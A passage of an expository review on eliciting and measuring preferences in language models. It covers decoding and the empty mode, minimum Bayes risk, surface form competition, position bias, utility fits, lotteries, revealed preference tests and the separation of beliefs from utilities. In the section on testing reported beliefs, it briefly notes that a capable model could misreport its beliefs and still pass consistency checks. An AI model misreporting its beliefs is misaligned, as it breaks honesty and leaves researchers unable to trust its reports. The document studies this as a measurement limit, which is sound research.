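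This can happen because every token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a good translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of $0.8^{20}$, or 0.012. An empty translation with a probability of 0.02 is more probable, even though sampling would return it only once in 50 tries. The problem is most common with long sentences. In Stahlberg and Byrne's data, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

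Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for failing to represent what a translation has to convey. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the practice of seeking the most probable text, or mode. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation models for six language directions. The empty translation appeared for at most a third of the sentences in any test set, and then only about once in the 1,000 samples. When they translated Sinhala sentences from outside the training domain into English, all 1,000 samples were different for 87 percent of the sentences. When probability is spread this thinly, being the most probable text means very little, and Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary".

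A perfect model could have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. One training example in a trillion contains one of ten junk texts instead. Each junk text then has a probability of $10^{-13}$, and each good abstract about $10^{-30}$. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly has a junk text as its mode, though it would almost never generate one by sampling.

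Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the modes of three language models with 7 billion parameters. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts with the pretrained model LLaMA, 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, and when Alpaca's or Guanaco's mode was empty, the prompt was generally much more open-ended. This pattern fits the argument about abstracts, though the models are from 2023.

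Sampling has the opposite weakness. In another of their examples, a model has learned from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Only about one sample in 38,000 would have no mistakes, but the mode would be perfectly spelled. So whether the mode or a sample better summarizes what the model has learned depends on the kind of noise in the training text.

Restricting the search to texts of one length removes much of the trouble. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a fixed length with a translation model and a model that writes short stories, and the results were nearly always fluent once the length was sufficient. Stahlberg and Byrne got a similar result when they fixed the length to that of the human translation. Their search scored 37.9 on the sentences where it was practical, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Probability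 therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to quality among texts of the same length and a poor one across lengths. A forced choice between two labels restricts the options much further and so avoids the problem of empty answers, but an experimenter who compares a short written option with a long one still has to deal with the effect of length.

### Taking utility from outside the model

Eikema and Aziz recommend a rule from decision theory, minimum Bayes risk decoding. The rule uses the model's probabilities as beliefs about what the right answer might be. A separate utility function $u(h,y)$ gives the value of answering $h$ when the ideal answer would have been $y$. The decoder then picks the answer with the highest expected utility:

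$$h^*=\arg\max_h\sum_y P(y)\,u(h,y)$$

In the coast example, suppose an answer is worth 1 if it matches the ideal text exactly and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of each answer is then its probability, so "Drive there" has the highest, at 0.36. Choosing the mode is thus a special case of minimum Bayes risk, with a utility function that gives no credit for near matches.

Now suppose an answer is worth 1 if it names the right means of transport, and 0.6 if it names one form of public transport when another would have been ideal. "Drive there" scores 0.40, which includes the probability of "Drive down" because both name the same means of transport. "Take the train" scores 0.2 from its own probability and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from the combined probability of the bus and the ferry, so it wins with 0.44, although the probabilities haven't changed. The preference for the train comes from the utility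 function, which whoever wrote it can change without changing the model.

Eikema and Aziz approximated minimum Bayes risk by drawing 30 translations from the model and using them as both the candidates and the possible ideal answers. Their utility was METEOR, another measure of similarity between translations. On text like the training data, minimum Bayes risk scored 30.2 averaged over all six translation directions, compared with 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single random sample. On other text, minimum Bayes risk scored 28.8 and beam search 28.6. The comparison favours minimum Bayes risk because METEOR was both the utility it maximised and the final measure of quality.

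Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organise a yearly translation competition, raised that worry again in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that rankings by automatic metrics may favour systems that use minimum Bayes risk or similar methods to choose among their own outputs, and they left the official ranking to human judges. Daheim and Gurevych (2026) note more generally, in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, that minimum Bayes risk is optimal for the chosen utility but comes with no guarantee for any other.

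Since 2024, researchers have applied minimum Bayes risk decoding beyond translation, where good answers tend to resemble one another. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a language model to judge how well one response matches another, and this beat greedy decoding on two instruction-following benchmarks. With simpler similarity measures, the rule tends to pick compromises. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard minimum Bayes risk picks a response that mixes the two, because the mixture partly resembles every other sample. Across 3,000 constructed cases, the chosen response was the best of its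 kind only 36 percent of the time with one common similarity measure and 48 percent with another. They changed the utility function to count mostly the resemblance between responses of the same kind, which raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points on one benchmark.

Daheim and Gurevych separate beliefs from utilities more sharply. In their work on peer review, one distribution gives the chance that a paper deserves each score, and a utility function rates how well each candidate review fits each score. The program picks the review with the highest expected rating. The probabilities are about the paper's score rather than the reviews being compared, much as a traveller in ordinary decision theory has beliefs about the weather and utilities for getting wet or staying dry. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related method that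 chooses among the structures that answers express instead of among the sampled sentences. If the answers are numbers, for example, the best compromise can be an average that no sample contained.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When the model's own probabilities ranked the partial answers, widening the beam brought no benefit at any width. Much wider beams did help when a process reward model, a network that scores steps of reasoning, ranked the partial answers instead. As in translation, the model's probabilities were useful for generating candidate answers but poor for choosing among them.

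The engineers who get the best results from whole-text probabilities usually treat them as beliefs and supply the preferences themselves, but this doesn't prove that a model lacks preferences over answers.

### One option in many wordings

Suppose that the three continuations of "Take" are "the train", "a train" and "trains", instead of separate options for the bus, the train and the ferry. The probabilities are the same, but all three answers now express one option, taking the train, which has a total probability of 0.6. "Drive there" is still the most probable text at 0.36, but it no longer expresses the most probable option, because driving has a total probability of only 0.4.

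Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021. Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, so an option with many natural wordings looks weak if a researcher scores only one of them. Comparing only "Take the train" with "Drive there" gives a log-odds gap of 0.59 in favour of driving, but comparing the totals across wordings gives a gap of 0.41 in favour of the train. The extra wordings outside the menu give the train too little weight, whereas the second copy of the book in Debreu's menu gave the book too much.

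One possible correction is to divide each text's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. If a neutral prompt gives "Take the train" a probability of 0.05 and "Drive there" 0.12, then the question about the coast has made the first text four times as likely and the second three times as likely, so the train ranks higher by this measure. The ratio resembles the log-ratio that recovers the reward after preference training, and it has a similar limitation. It measures how much the question raised each text's probability, not how often the model would recommend each option.

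Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings is more direct. MoralChoice, a moral survey by Scherrer and colleagues (2023), describes scenarios with two possible actions and defines an action's likelihood as the total probability of all the texts that express it. Nobody can list all those texts, but one can estimate the total by sampling answers and sorting them by the action they recommend. In the example, about 60 out of 100 answers would recommend the train and about 40 would recommend driving.

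Sorting the answers requires judgement. "Take the train unless you have luggage" might count as a vote for the train, as a separate option or as no answer. If a model refuses to answer in 90 runs out of 100 and picks the train in 6 of the other 10, the train's share of clear answers is 60 percent, but that share describes a small and possibly unusual part of the model's behaviour. Researchers who report the share should also report the refusals.

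Labels let a researcher skip sorting the answers, provided that the model starts its answer with a label. Suppose a prompt offers driving as "A" and the train as "B", and the model's first-token probabilities are 0.02 for "A", 0.01 for "B" and 0.90 for "I". A researcher who discards everything but the labels and rescales gets 67 percent for driving, but that figure reflects only the 3 percent of answers that open with a bare label. Of the answers that start with "I", 80 percent continue as "I would choose B" and the rest as "I would choose A". Over all written answers, the train therefore gets at least 0.73 and driving about 0.20.

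Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that first-token probabilities often fail to match the answers that instruction-tuned models write out. A low combined probability for the option labels is a warning sign that is easy to check, but a high one is reassuring only if the model is using those tokens as labels. If "A" is the label for driving, for example, an answer that begins "A train would be quickest" would be counted as a choice to drive.

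Researchers can instead measure probabilities at the token that identifies the option, as Sun and Zhang did with their two brands. After "I would choose", the probabilities of "A" and "B" describe the decision, but only for answers that begin with those words. Other openings may lead to different probabilities, and the overall choice rate is an average across all openings.

### Models that reason before answering

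The same averaging matters far more when a model writes out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens before the answer. Let $c$ be one such chain. The probability that the model chooses x is

$$P(x)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(x\mid c)$$

Suppose that 73 percent of the chains end in favour of x and the rest in favour of y. The label for x has a probability of 0.99 after a chain that favours x and 0.01 after one that favours y. The choice probability is then 0.73 × 0.99 + 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.725. But anyone who generates one chain and reads the label's probability will see either 0.99 or 0.01.

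The 0.99 mainly reflects how reliably the label follows from the reasoning already written. If the chain had ended with "so the train is better", almost any competent model would go on to name the train, whatever it would have chosen without that sentence. This would explain why a brief explanation nearly always settled GPT-4o's verdict in the tests of language models as judges. But probabilities can also be extreme without reasoning. When Daheim and Gurevych simply asked Qwen3-14B for a review score, it gave one score a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0.

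The average has to be over probabilities, not log-odds. In the example, the log-odds gap is 4.6 after 73 percent of the chains and −4.6 after the others. The average gap is 2.1, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.89, while averaging the probabilities gives the correct value of 0.725. The error would grow if the label probabilities became more extreme, even if 73 percent of the chains still favoured x.

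Averaging also removes most of the advantage that recorded probabilities have for single-token answers. With chains like these, estimating the choice probability to within one percentage point takes about 7,300 runs using the label probabilities and about 7,600 using counts of final answers. Nearly all the variation comes from the chains, so researchers lose little by counting answers when a company hides its model's probabilities.

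The effect of temperature also becomes harder to undo, because temperature acts on every token of the chain and not only on the label. Suppose the reasoning has two forks, and the model chooses x only if it takes the likelier branch at both, each with a probability of 0.65, and otherwise chooses y. At temperature 1, it chooses x 42 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of each likelier branch rises to 78 percent and that of x to 60 percent, so the model now usually chooses x instead of y. Under greedy decoding, it always chooses x. A reasoning model's choice rate therefore depends on both the network and its decoding settings, and no simple rescaling converts the rate at one temperature into the rate at another.

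## How can preferences be elicited from a language model?

To elicit preferences, a researcher needs a question, a way of reading the answer, and a formula that turns answers into a ranking or a utility scale. Economists and psychologists designed most of these questions for people. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations without one answer influencing the next. But people in preference experiments usually receive money or goods that depend on their choices, and it's unclear what could serve the same purpose for a model.

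### Three ways to read an answer

Researchers most often ask the model to make a forced choice between two outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". In each prompt, they labelled two outcomes "A" and "B", asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with one letter.

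With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the logits of the two labels. Buchanan and Foster start the model's answer with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be a label. Some vocabularies have several tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, and the researcher has to add their probabilities. One run then gives the exact log-odds gap. The labels don't always get all the probability. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of it on other tokens.

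Sampling a model's answer repeatedly and counting how often it picks each option works even when a company hides the model's logits. Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times at temperature 1. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, since a model that picks one option 74 percent of the time will pick it in all ten samples about one time in twenty. Fitting all the pairs together improves the estimate because each option appears in several comparisons.

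The model can also write a number, such as a rating, a price or a probability. This works for almost any question, and the model can reason before answering. But the number need not match the model's choices, as with the written percentages for travel destinations. Suppose a model gives x a label probability of 0.73, picks x in 8 samples out of 10, and writes that it would pick x 90 percent of the time. The first two figures measure the same quantity, though the second has sampling error. The third is the model's report of that quantity and could be wrong.

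### Correcting for position

Suppose x is "A" and y is "B", and the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 3. The researcher swaps the options, and "A" is still ahead, now by 1. If the label or its place in the list adds a fixed premium $b$ to "A", and the preference for x over y is worth $d$, then

$$b+d=3,\qquad b-d=1$$

Half the difference between the two gaps is the model's preference for x, $d=1$, and half their sum is its bias toward answering "A", $b=2$. Other ways of combining the two orders give different results.

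| Method | x listed as "A" | x listed as "B" | Combined result for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the difference between the gaps | x ahead by 3 | x behind by 1 | Gap of 1, or 73% |
| Average of the probabilities | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With the options shuffled, the model would pick x 61 percent of the time when sampled at temperature 1 and half the time under greedy decoding. The 73 percent figure estimates how often it would pick x without the premium.

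Buchanan and Foster use half the difference, while Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, which amounts to averaging the probabilities. With a fixed premium, averaging keeps the direction of every preference but distorts the sizes. The 61 percent corresponds to a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. If another pair has a true gap of 5 and the same premium of 2, averaging gives 97.6 percent, or a gap of 3.7. The second gap then looks about eight times as large as the first, when it is five times as large.

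Half the difference is right only if the premium is the same in both orders of a pair, though it can vary from one pair to another. It would be wrong, for instance, if a model gave extra weight to the first option only when its description was long. To measure the premium directly, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two identical copies of each of 170 portfolios, so any gap had to come from the labels or their order. Most of the models strongly favoured one label.

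### Fitting scores to pairs

A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million answers, so Mazeika and colleagues used a procedure that repeatedly picks the pairs likely to be most informative. They then fitted a score to each outcome.

The simplest formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This always produces scores, even when no scores could reproduce the data. In the earlier example, a language model picks x over y with probability 0.73, y over z with probability 0.73, and x over z with probability 0.60. The best-fitting scores are 0.46, 0 and −0.46, which predict rates of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.72. Each prediction is off by about 0.12, and the fit makes x over z the strongest preference when it is the weakest in the data.

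Researchers therefore check the scores against pairs left out of the fit. They usually count the share of pairs in which the model picks the higher-scoring option more often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an average share of 94 percent across seven models. But this check tests only the order of the options. The poor fit above would score 100 percent, because every predicted rate and every observed rate is above one half. Testing the sizes of the scores requires comparing the predicted rates with the observed ones.

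Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model in which each outcome has its own average utility $\mu$ and its own variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76 percent of the time. If the variance of y is 9 instead, the rate falls to 62 percent. A choice rate near one half can therefore mean a small difference in average utility or an outcome whose utility varies a lot. Letting variances differ between outcomes improves the fit to some data, but no variances can reproduce the three rates in the example.

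Both formulas assume that an option has the same utility, or the same distribution of utilities, whatever it is compared with. Neither can detect a preferential gap, because a forced choice always produces an answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) addresses this in a test with moral dilemmas by adding the answers "Equal" and "Depends". It leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports how often they occur, so the ranking covers only the cases in which the model chose one side of the dilemma.

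### The standard gamble

Pairwise scores come from choices between outcomes presented as certain. The standard gamble measures von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with lotteries, as in the traveller's choice between Bangkok and a chance of Cardiff. The researcher offers the model a choice between a middle option y for certain and a lottery that gives the best option x with probability $p$ and the worst option z otherwise, and looks for the $p$ at which the model is indifferent.

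Suppose a fit to pairwise choices assigns the options z, y and x scores of 0, 1 and 2. If these scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, an even lottery over x and z has an expected utility of $0.5\times2+0.5\times0=1$, the same as y, so the model should be indifferent between the lottery and getting y for certain. If it is indifferent at some other probability of x, the scores may still rank the options correctly, but they don't predict the model's choices under risk.

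Position effects are especially troublesome here because the method involves finding the point where preference is weakest. Suppose the model's preference for the lottery over y is $2p-1$ logits, and "A" has the premium of 2 from the earlier example. The gap in favour of "A" is $2p+1$ when the lottery is "A" and $3-2p$ when it is "B". Both gaps are positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so a greedily decoded model always picks "A" and never appears indifferent. Subtracting the second gap from the first and halving the result recovers the assumed preference, $2p-1$, which is zero at $p=0.5$.

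A single indifference point also comes with no estimate of its error. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) makes this point about a version of the standard gamble given to people, and models the probability of accepting each gamble with a logistic function. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the amount of noise along with the utilities instead of fixing it in advance. It measures accuracy using the ratio of utility to noise, because only that ratio can be inferred from choices.

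Mazeika and colleagues test the same property without searching for indifference. They add lotteries to the list of options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They then use pairwise choices to fit a score to each lottery and compare that score with the average score of the lottery's prizes.

### Certainty equivalents and price lists

If the prizes are sums of money, the researcher can hold the lottery fixed and vary the sure payment. Suppose a model is indifferent between £700 and an even chance of £2,000 or nothing. Then £700 is the lottery's certainty equivalent, and the utility of £700 is halfway between the utilities of nothing and £2,000. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of £700 or nothing is the amount whose utility is a quarter of the way up, and the researcher can trace the rest of the utility curve by repeating the process. The method works only for prizes that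 vary in amount.

Mazeika and colleagues applied the same method to delayed rewards. Models chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 one to sixty months later. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the later sum worth as much as $1,000 now. The main analysis excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so its results describe only models that chose consistently enough to measure.

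A price list puts a series of such choices in order. In the version the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the chance of winning the higher prize in either lottery rises in steps of 10 percentage points, from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the tenth. Suppose the safer lottery pays £20 or £16 and the riskier one pays £38 or £1. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and switches to the riskier one at the fifth, while someone whose utility is the square root of the payment switches at the seventh.

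The switching row gives only a range for risk aversion, and the range depends on the assumed formula for the utility of money. The method also assumes a single switch. If all ten rows are in one prompt, the model generates each answer after seeing the previous ones, so a single switch may only show that it continued a pattern. Asking about each row in a fresh conversation avoids this, but then the model may switch more than once, and the researcher needs a formula that allows for errors.

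Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit such a formula to 15 kinds of choice task, including three price lists about the environment. For every option, their utility function weights the model's own payoff, another player's payoff, the inequality between the two payoffs, and an environmental outcome. In this formula, the model chooses by softmax over utilities with probability $1-\epsilon$ and at random with probability $\epsilon$.

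These random lapses limit how high a choice rate can go. If 10 percent of choices between two options are lapses, the model picks even an overwhelmingly preferred option only 95 percent of the time. A rate of 95 percent could therefore come from a huge utility gap with lapses or a gap of 2.9 without them. Distinguishing these explanations requires choice rates from a set of menus with small and large utility gaps, since lapses put the same ceiling on all of them.

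### Describing options by their attributes

Pairwise fits give every outcome its own score, so they can't predict anything about an outcome that wasn't on the list. Attribute-based discrete choice, as in McFadden's conditional logit, can do this, because it estimates a weight for each feature of an option. For a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, Buchanan and Foster assume

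$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\beta$ measures risk aversion. One of their prompts offers a return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, or a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The terms in brackets are 125 and 544, so the riskier portfolio has the higher utility whenever $\beta$ is below $7/419$, or 0.017. A single choice shows only which side of that threshold $\beta$ is on. Buchanan and Foster therefore selected 680 pairs with different trade-offs for the open-weight models and asked about each pair in both orders.

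Their estimates of $\beta$ run from 0.003 to 0.011, so all twelve models should favour the riskier portfolio in this prompt. But the formula predicts that Gemma 4 31B picks it more than 99.9 percent of the time and Ministral 3 8B only about 55 percent of the time. Ministral is more risk-averse, but most of the difference comes from $\kappa$, which converts utility into logits and is fifteen times as large for Gemma.

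The formula explains between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps. Because these logits have no sampling error, the remaining variation is a real departure from the formula, such as an effect of round numbers or a different attitude to risk. The fit shows that one number for risk and one for scale summarise the choices well within this range of portfolios, but it doesn't show that the models represent anything like $\beta$.

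### Budget choices

In a budget choice, the model chooses an amount of each good instead of a single option. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on apples and pears. On the first day apples cost £1 and pears £2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On the second day the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8, so the model revealed a preference for the first basket on the first day and the opposite preference on the second.

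These choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that if choices reveal a preference for bundle A over bundle B, directly or through a chain of comparisons, GARP requires that no choice directly reveal a strict preference for B over A. A set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good could have produced all of them. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) states a general version of this theorem, which developed from work by Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982.

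The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest share of the budget at which the contradictions disappear, and it equals 1 when there are no violations. In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 80 percent of the budget, so the index is 0.8.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) was an early test of whether a language model's choices satisfy the axiom. It used 100 sets of choices in each of four areas. There were no violations in 95 of the sets about risk, 89 about time, 81 about other people's payoffs and 92 about food, a better record than that of the human subjects. Among simulated subjects, 99.9 percent violated the axiom, so chance does not explain GPT's consistency.

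However, a simple program that always spends half its money on each good would never violate GARP, because its purchases match those of a shopper with a standard utility function. The paper partly addressed this by checking whether GPT bought less of a good when its price rose. GPT did so more reliably than people, but the half-and-half program would pass this check too. GARP tests only whether a utility function could explain the choices, not how strongly the model prefers one bundle to another.

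### Stated ratings

Asking the model to rate each option, perhaps from 0 to 10, takes the fewest questions. Rating 500 options takes 500 questions, whereas comparing every pair would take more than 100,000. But a single list of ratings can't reveal incoherence, just as the logits from a single prompt can't, so the researcher has to compare ratings across different wordings of the question or check them against the model's choices.

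Using ratings as cardinal utilities assumes that the steps between scores are equal and that a 7 means the same thing in every prompt, but asking for a rating ensures neither. Ratings also produce many ties, and a model that gives two outcomes an 8 may still clearly prefer one when it has to choose between them.

Researchers distinguish stated from revealed preferences in language models, but they define the terms differently. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices stated preferences because the prompt asks directly what the model would prefer. *Mind the Gap* treats a choice between two actions in a moral dilemma as a revealed preference. In both cases the model answers a question about a hypothetical situation, so the question itself is a better guide to what was measured than either label.

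### Separating beliefs from utilities

When an outcome is uncertain, a choice depends on how probable the model takes each outcome to be as well as on how much it values it. Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient is ill. Let $p$ be its probability of illness, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. The model should diagnose an illness if

$$p\,c_{FN}>(1-p)\,c_{FP}$$

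A model that assigns an illness a probability of 0.2 will diagnose it if the model weights a missed illness five times as heavily as a false alarm, because the expected loss from not diagnosing (0.2 × 5 = 1.0) exceeds the expected loss from diagnosing (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 will also diagnose it if it weights the two errors equally, so the diagnosis alone can't distinguish the two cases.

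A standard gamble avoids the problem by stating the probabilities, provided that the model accepts them. Most real decisions don't come with probabilities attached. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked for beliefs and decisions separately. They gave four models medical evidence about heart disease, diabetes, or fever or crying in infants. In one conversation the model wrote the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it saw the same evidence and diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, assuming a softmax over expected costs:

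$$P(\text{ill})\propto e^{-(1-p)c_{FP}},\quad P(\text{healthy})\propto e^{-p\,c_{FN}},\quad P(\text{defer})\propto e^{-c_{\text{defer}}}$$

Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because the scale of the noise is unknown. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their cost ratios. The table gives the percentage of decisions that minimised expected cost under each set of costs.

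| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, case by case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage because they were fitted to the model's decisions. Even so, the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and of DeepSeek R1 describe those models' decisions poorly. For Llama, the costs stated case by case did almost as well as the fitted ones. The percentages also need a baseline, because some models deferred in nearly every case, and always guessing "defer" would predict their decisions almost perfectly.

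The last column shows that beliefs and costs don't separate cleanly. Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive and raised the fitted cost of deferring. It should have changed only the model's beliefs, or nothing at all if the probability was the model's own estimate. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probabilities and held the fitted costs fixed, the predicted and actual improvements in the decisions had a correlation of −0.26. The correlation was 0.75 with new costs, but those were fitted to the same decisions the formula was meant to explain.

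The estimates also depend on whether the model bases its decision on the probability it writes down. Random errors in the written probability hardly matter, since shifting the probabilities by about 10 percent on average changed the typical cost ratio by 2.5 percent or less. A systematic error would matter more. If a model considers a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad, it will diagnose an illness whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. But if it always reports half the true odds, it will report 0.33 at that threshold, and the fitted cost ratio will wrongly imply that it considers a missed illness twice as bad as a false alarm.

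### Testing the reported beliefs

Yamin and colleagues had tested such reports on the same diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Their tests assume nothing about the model's utilities except that they depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. The first test checks whether the model's decision reflects information about the patient that its reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent probability of an illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the illness but only 10 of the other 50 do, the decisions contain information that the reports lack.

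All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Predicting the patient's condition from both the decision and the report, rather than the report alone, reduced the error by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test asks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one clearly violated the condition. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an agent that holds the reported beliefs and roughly maximises expected utility. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

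Other work uses weaker or different assumptions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and compared these decisions with the models' reported chances of success. It assumed only that more money is better, and found the decisions approximately rational. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tries to measure models' beliefs from their actions, in settings including kidney disease screening and the party game Werewolf.

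In games, a choice also depends on planning. A player who contributes little to a shared pot may care little about the others, or may not have looked far enough ahead to see the benefit. Abels and colleagues estimate a model's preferences together with how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later rounds and how often it lapses. They tell the model what rule its partner will follow, so they don't have to estimate its beliefs about the partner. If two explanations fit the choices equally well, their method gives a wide range of estimates for both instead of selecting one.

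### What replaces real stakes?

Economists usually pay people according to their choices. They often pick one of a participant's choices at random at the end and carry it out, so choosing the less preferred option in any question risks a worse result. To elicit probabilities, they use scoring rules under which a person earns the most on average by reporting what she believes. These methods are called incentive-compatible, and they work because we can safely assume that participants want the money.

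Researchers cannot assume that a language model values a reward, and the model normally receives none. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify any particular utility for a model and hard to offer it a credible incentive in a simulation. A prompt can promise a tip or describe a penalty, but either is just more text for the model to condition on. If the answer changes, that may be because people in the training data write differently when money is involved.

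They tried a mild version of this by telling models that a scoring rule would judge their probabilities. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reports changed about as much as they did when the original question was repeated. Llama's changed considerably more. The stability of the first two suggests that their reports don't depend much on the wording of the question, but it doesn't show that the reports were honest, since a model that ignored the scoring rule would give the same result.

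When a model's choices have no real stakes, one alternative is to test whether its preferences are consistent across tasks. If choices between lotteries, budget choices and written ratings all imply the same utilities, the answers are less likely to be a product of one question format. But a model could also answer consistently by playing the same character in each task.

Another method is to give the choice consequences within the experiment. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did this in *AI Revealed Preferences* by having models carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model that chooses writing a poem over filling in a tax form then has to write the poem. This works as an incentive only if it matters to the model which task it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests that assumption directly by using outcomes from the models' fitted rankings in behavioural experiments.

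## Do a model's choices fit a single ranking?

Researchers can fit scores to a model's choices even when the choices contradict each other, so they need a separate test of whether the choices follow an order. Large models do well on such tests when the options differ widely, but they often fail when the options are close together or when a single contradiction counts as failure.

### Few cycles among 500 outcomes

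The best evidence for a single ranking comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 5 proprietary and 18 open-weight models (their appendix lists 28 open-weight models) to choose between pairs of outcomes from their set of 500. They pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, drew random triples of outcomes, and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell as the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose. It was below 1 percent for the largest models, while choosing by coin flip would give 25 percent. The fitted Thurstonian utilities also predicted choices more accurately in more capable models.

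Larger models were also more decisive, meaning they picked the same outcome more consistently when the options swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, but add that decisive preferences could still be "merely random arrangements". A model that chose at random once for each pair and then always repeated that choice would be perfectly decisive, but its preferences would form cycles at the chance rate.

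Decisiveness also affects the cycle rate, because the rate is a probability over sampled preferences. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z and follows that ranking in 60 percent of its answers on each pair. Sampling one answer per pair produces a cycle 24 percent of the time. If the model follows the ranking in 99 percent of its answers, the cycle rate falls to 1 percent. Part of the fall in cycles may therefore come from less random answers rather than a more coherent ranking.

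The 500 outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, so most comparisons are easy. A model could sort the outcomes into five equal groups, always prefer the better group, and choose by coin flip within each group. Its choices could form a cycle only among three outcomes from the same group. About 4 percent of triples are of this kind, and on average a quarter of those form cycles, so the model's cycle rate would be just under 1 percent even though it has no order among the 100 outcomes in each group. The best possible set of scores would predict about 90 percent of its choices, or 95 percent if there were ten groups. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an average of 94 percent, which lies between the two. These results are good evidence of a coarse ranking but much weaker evidence about the order of neighbouring outcomes.

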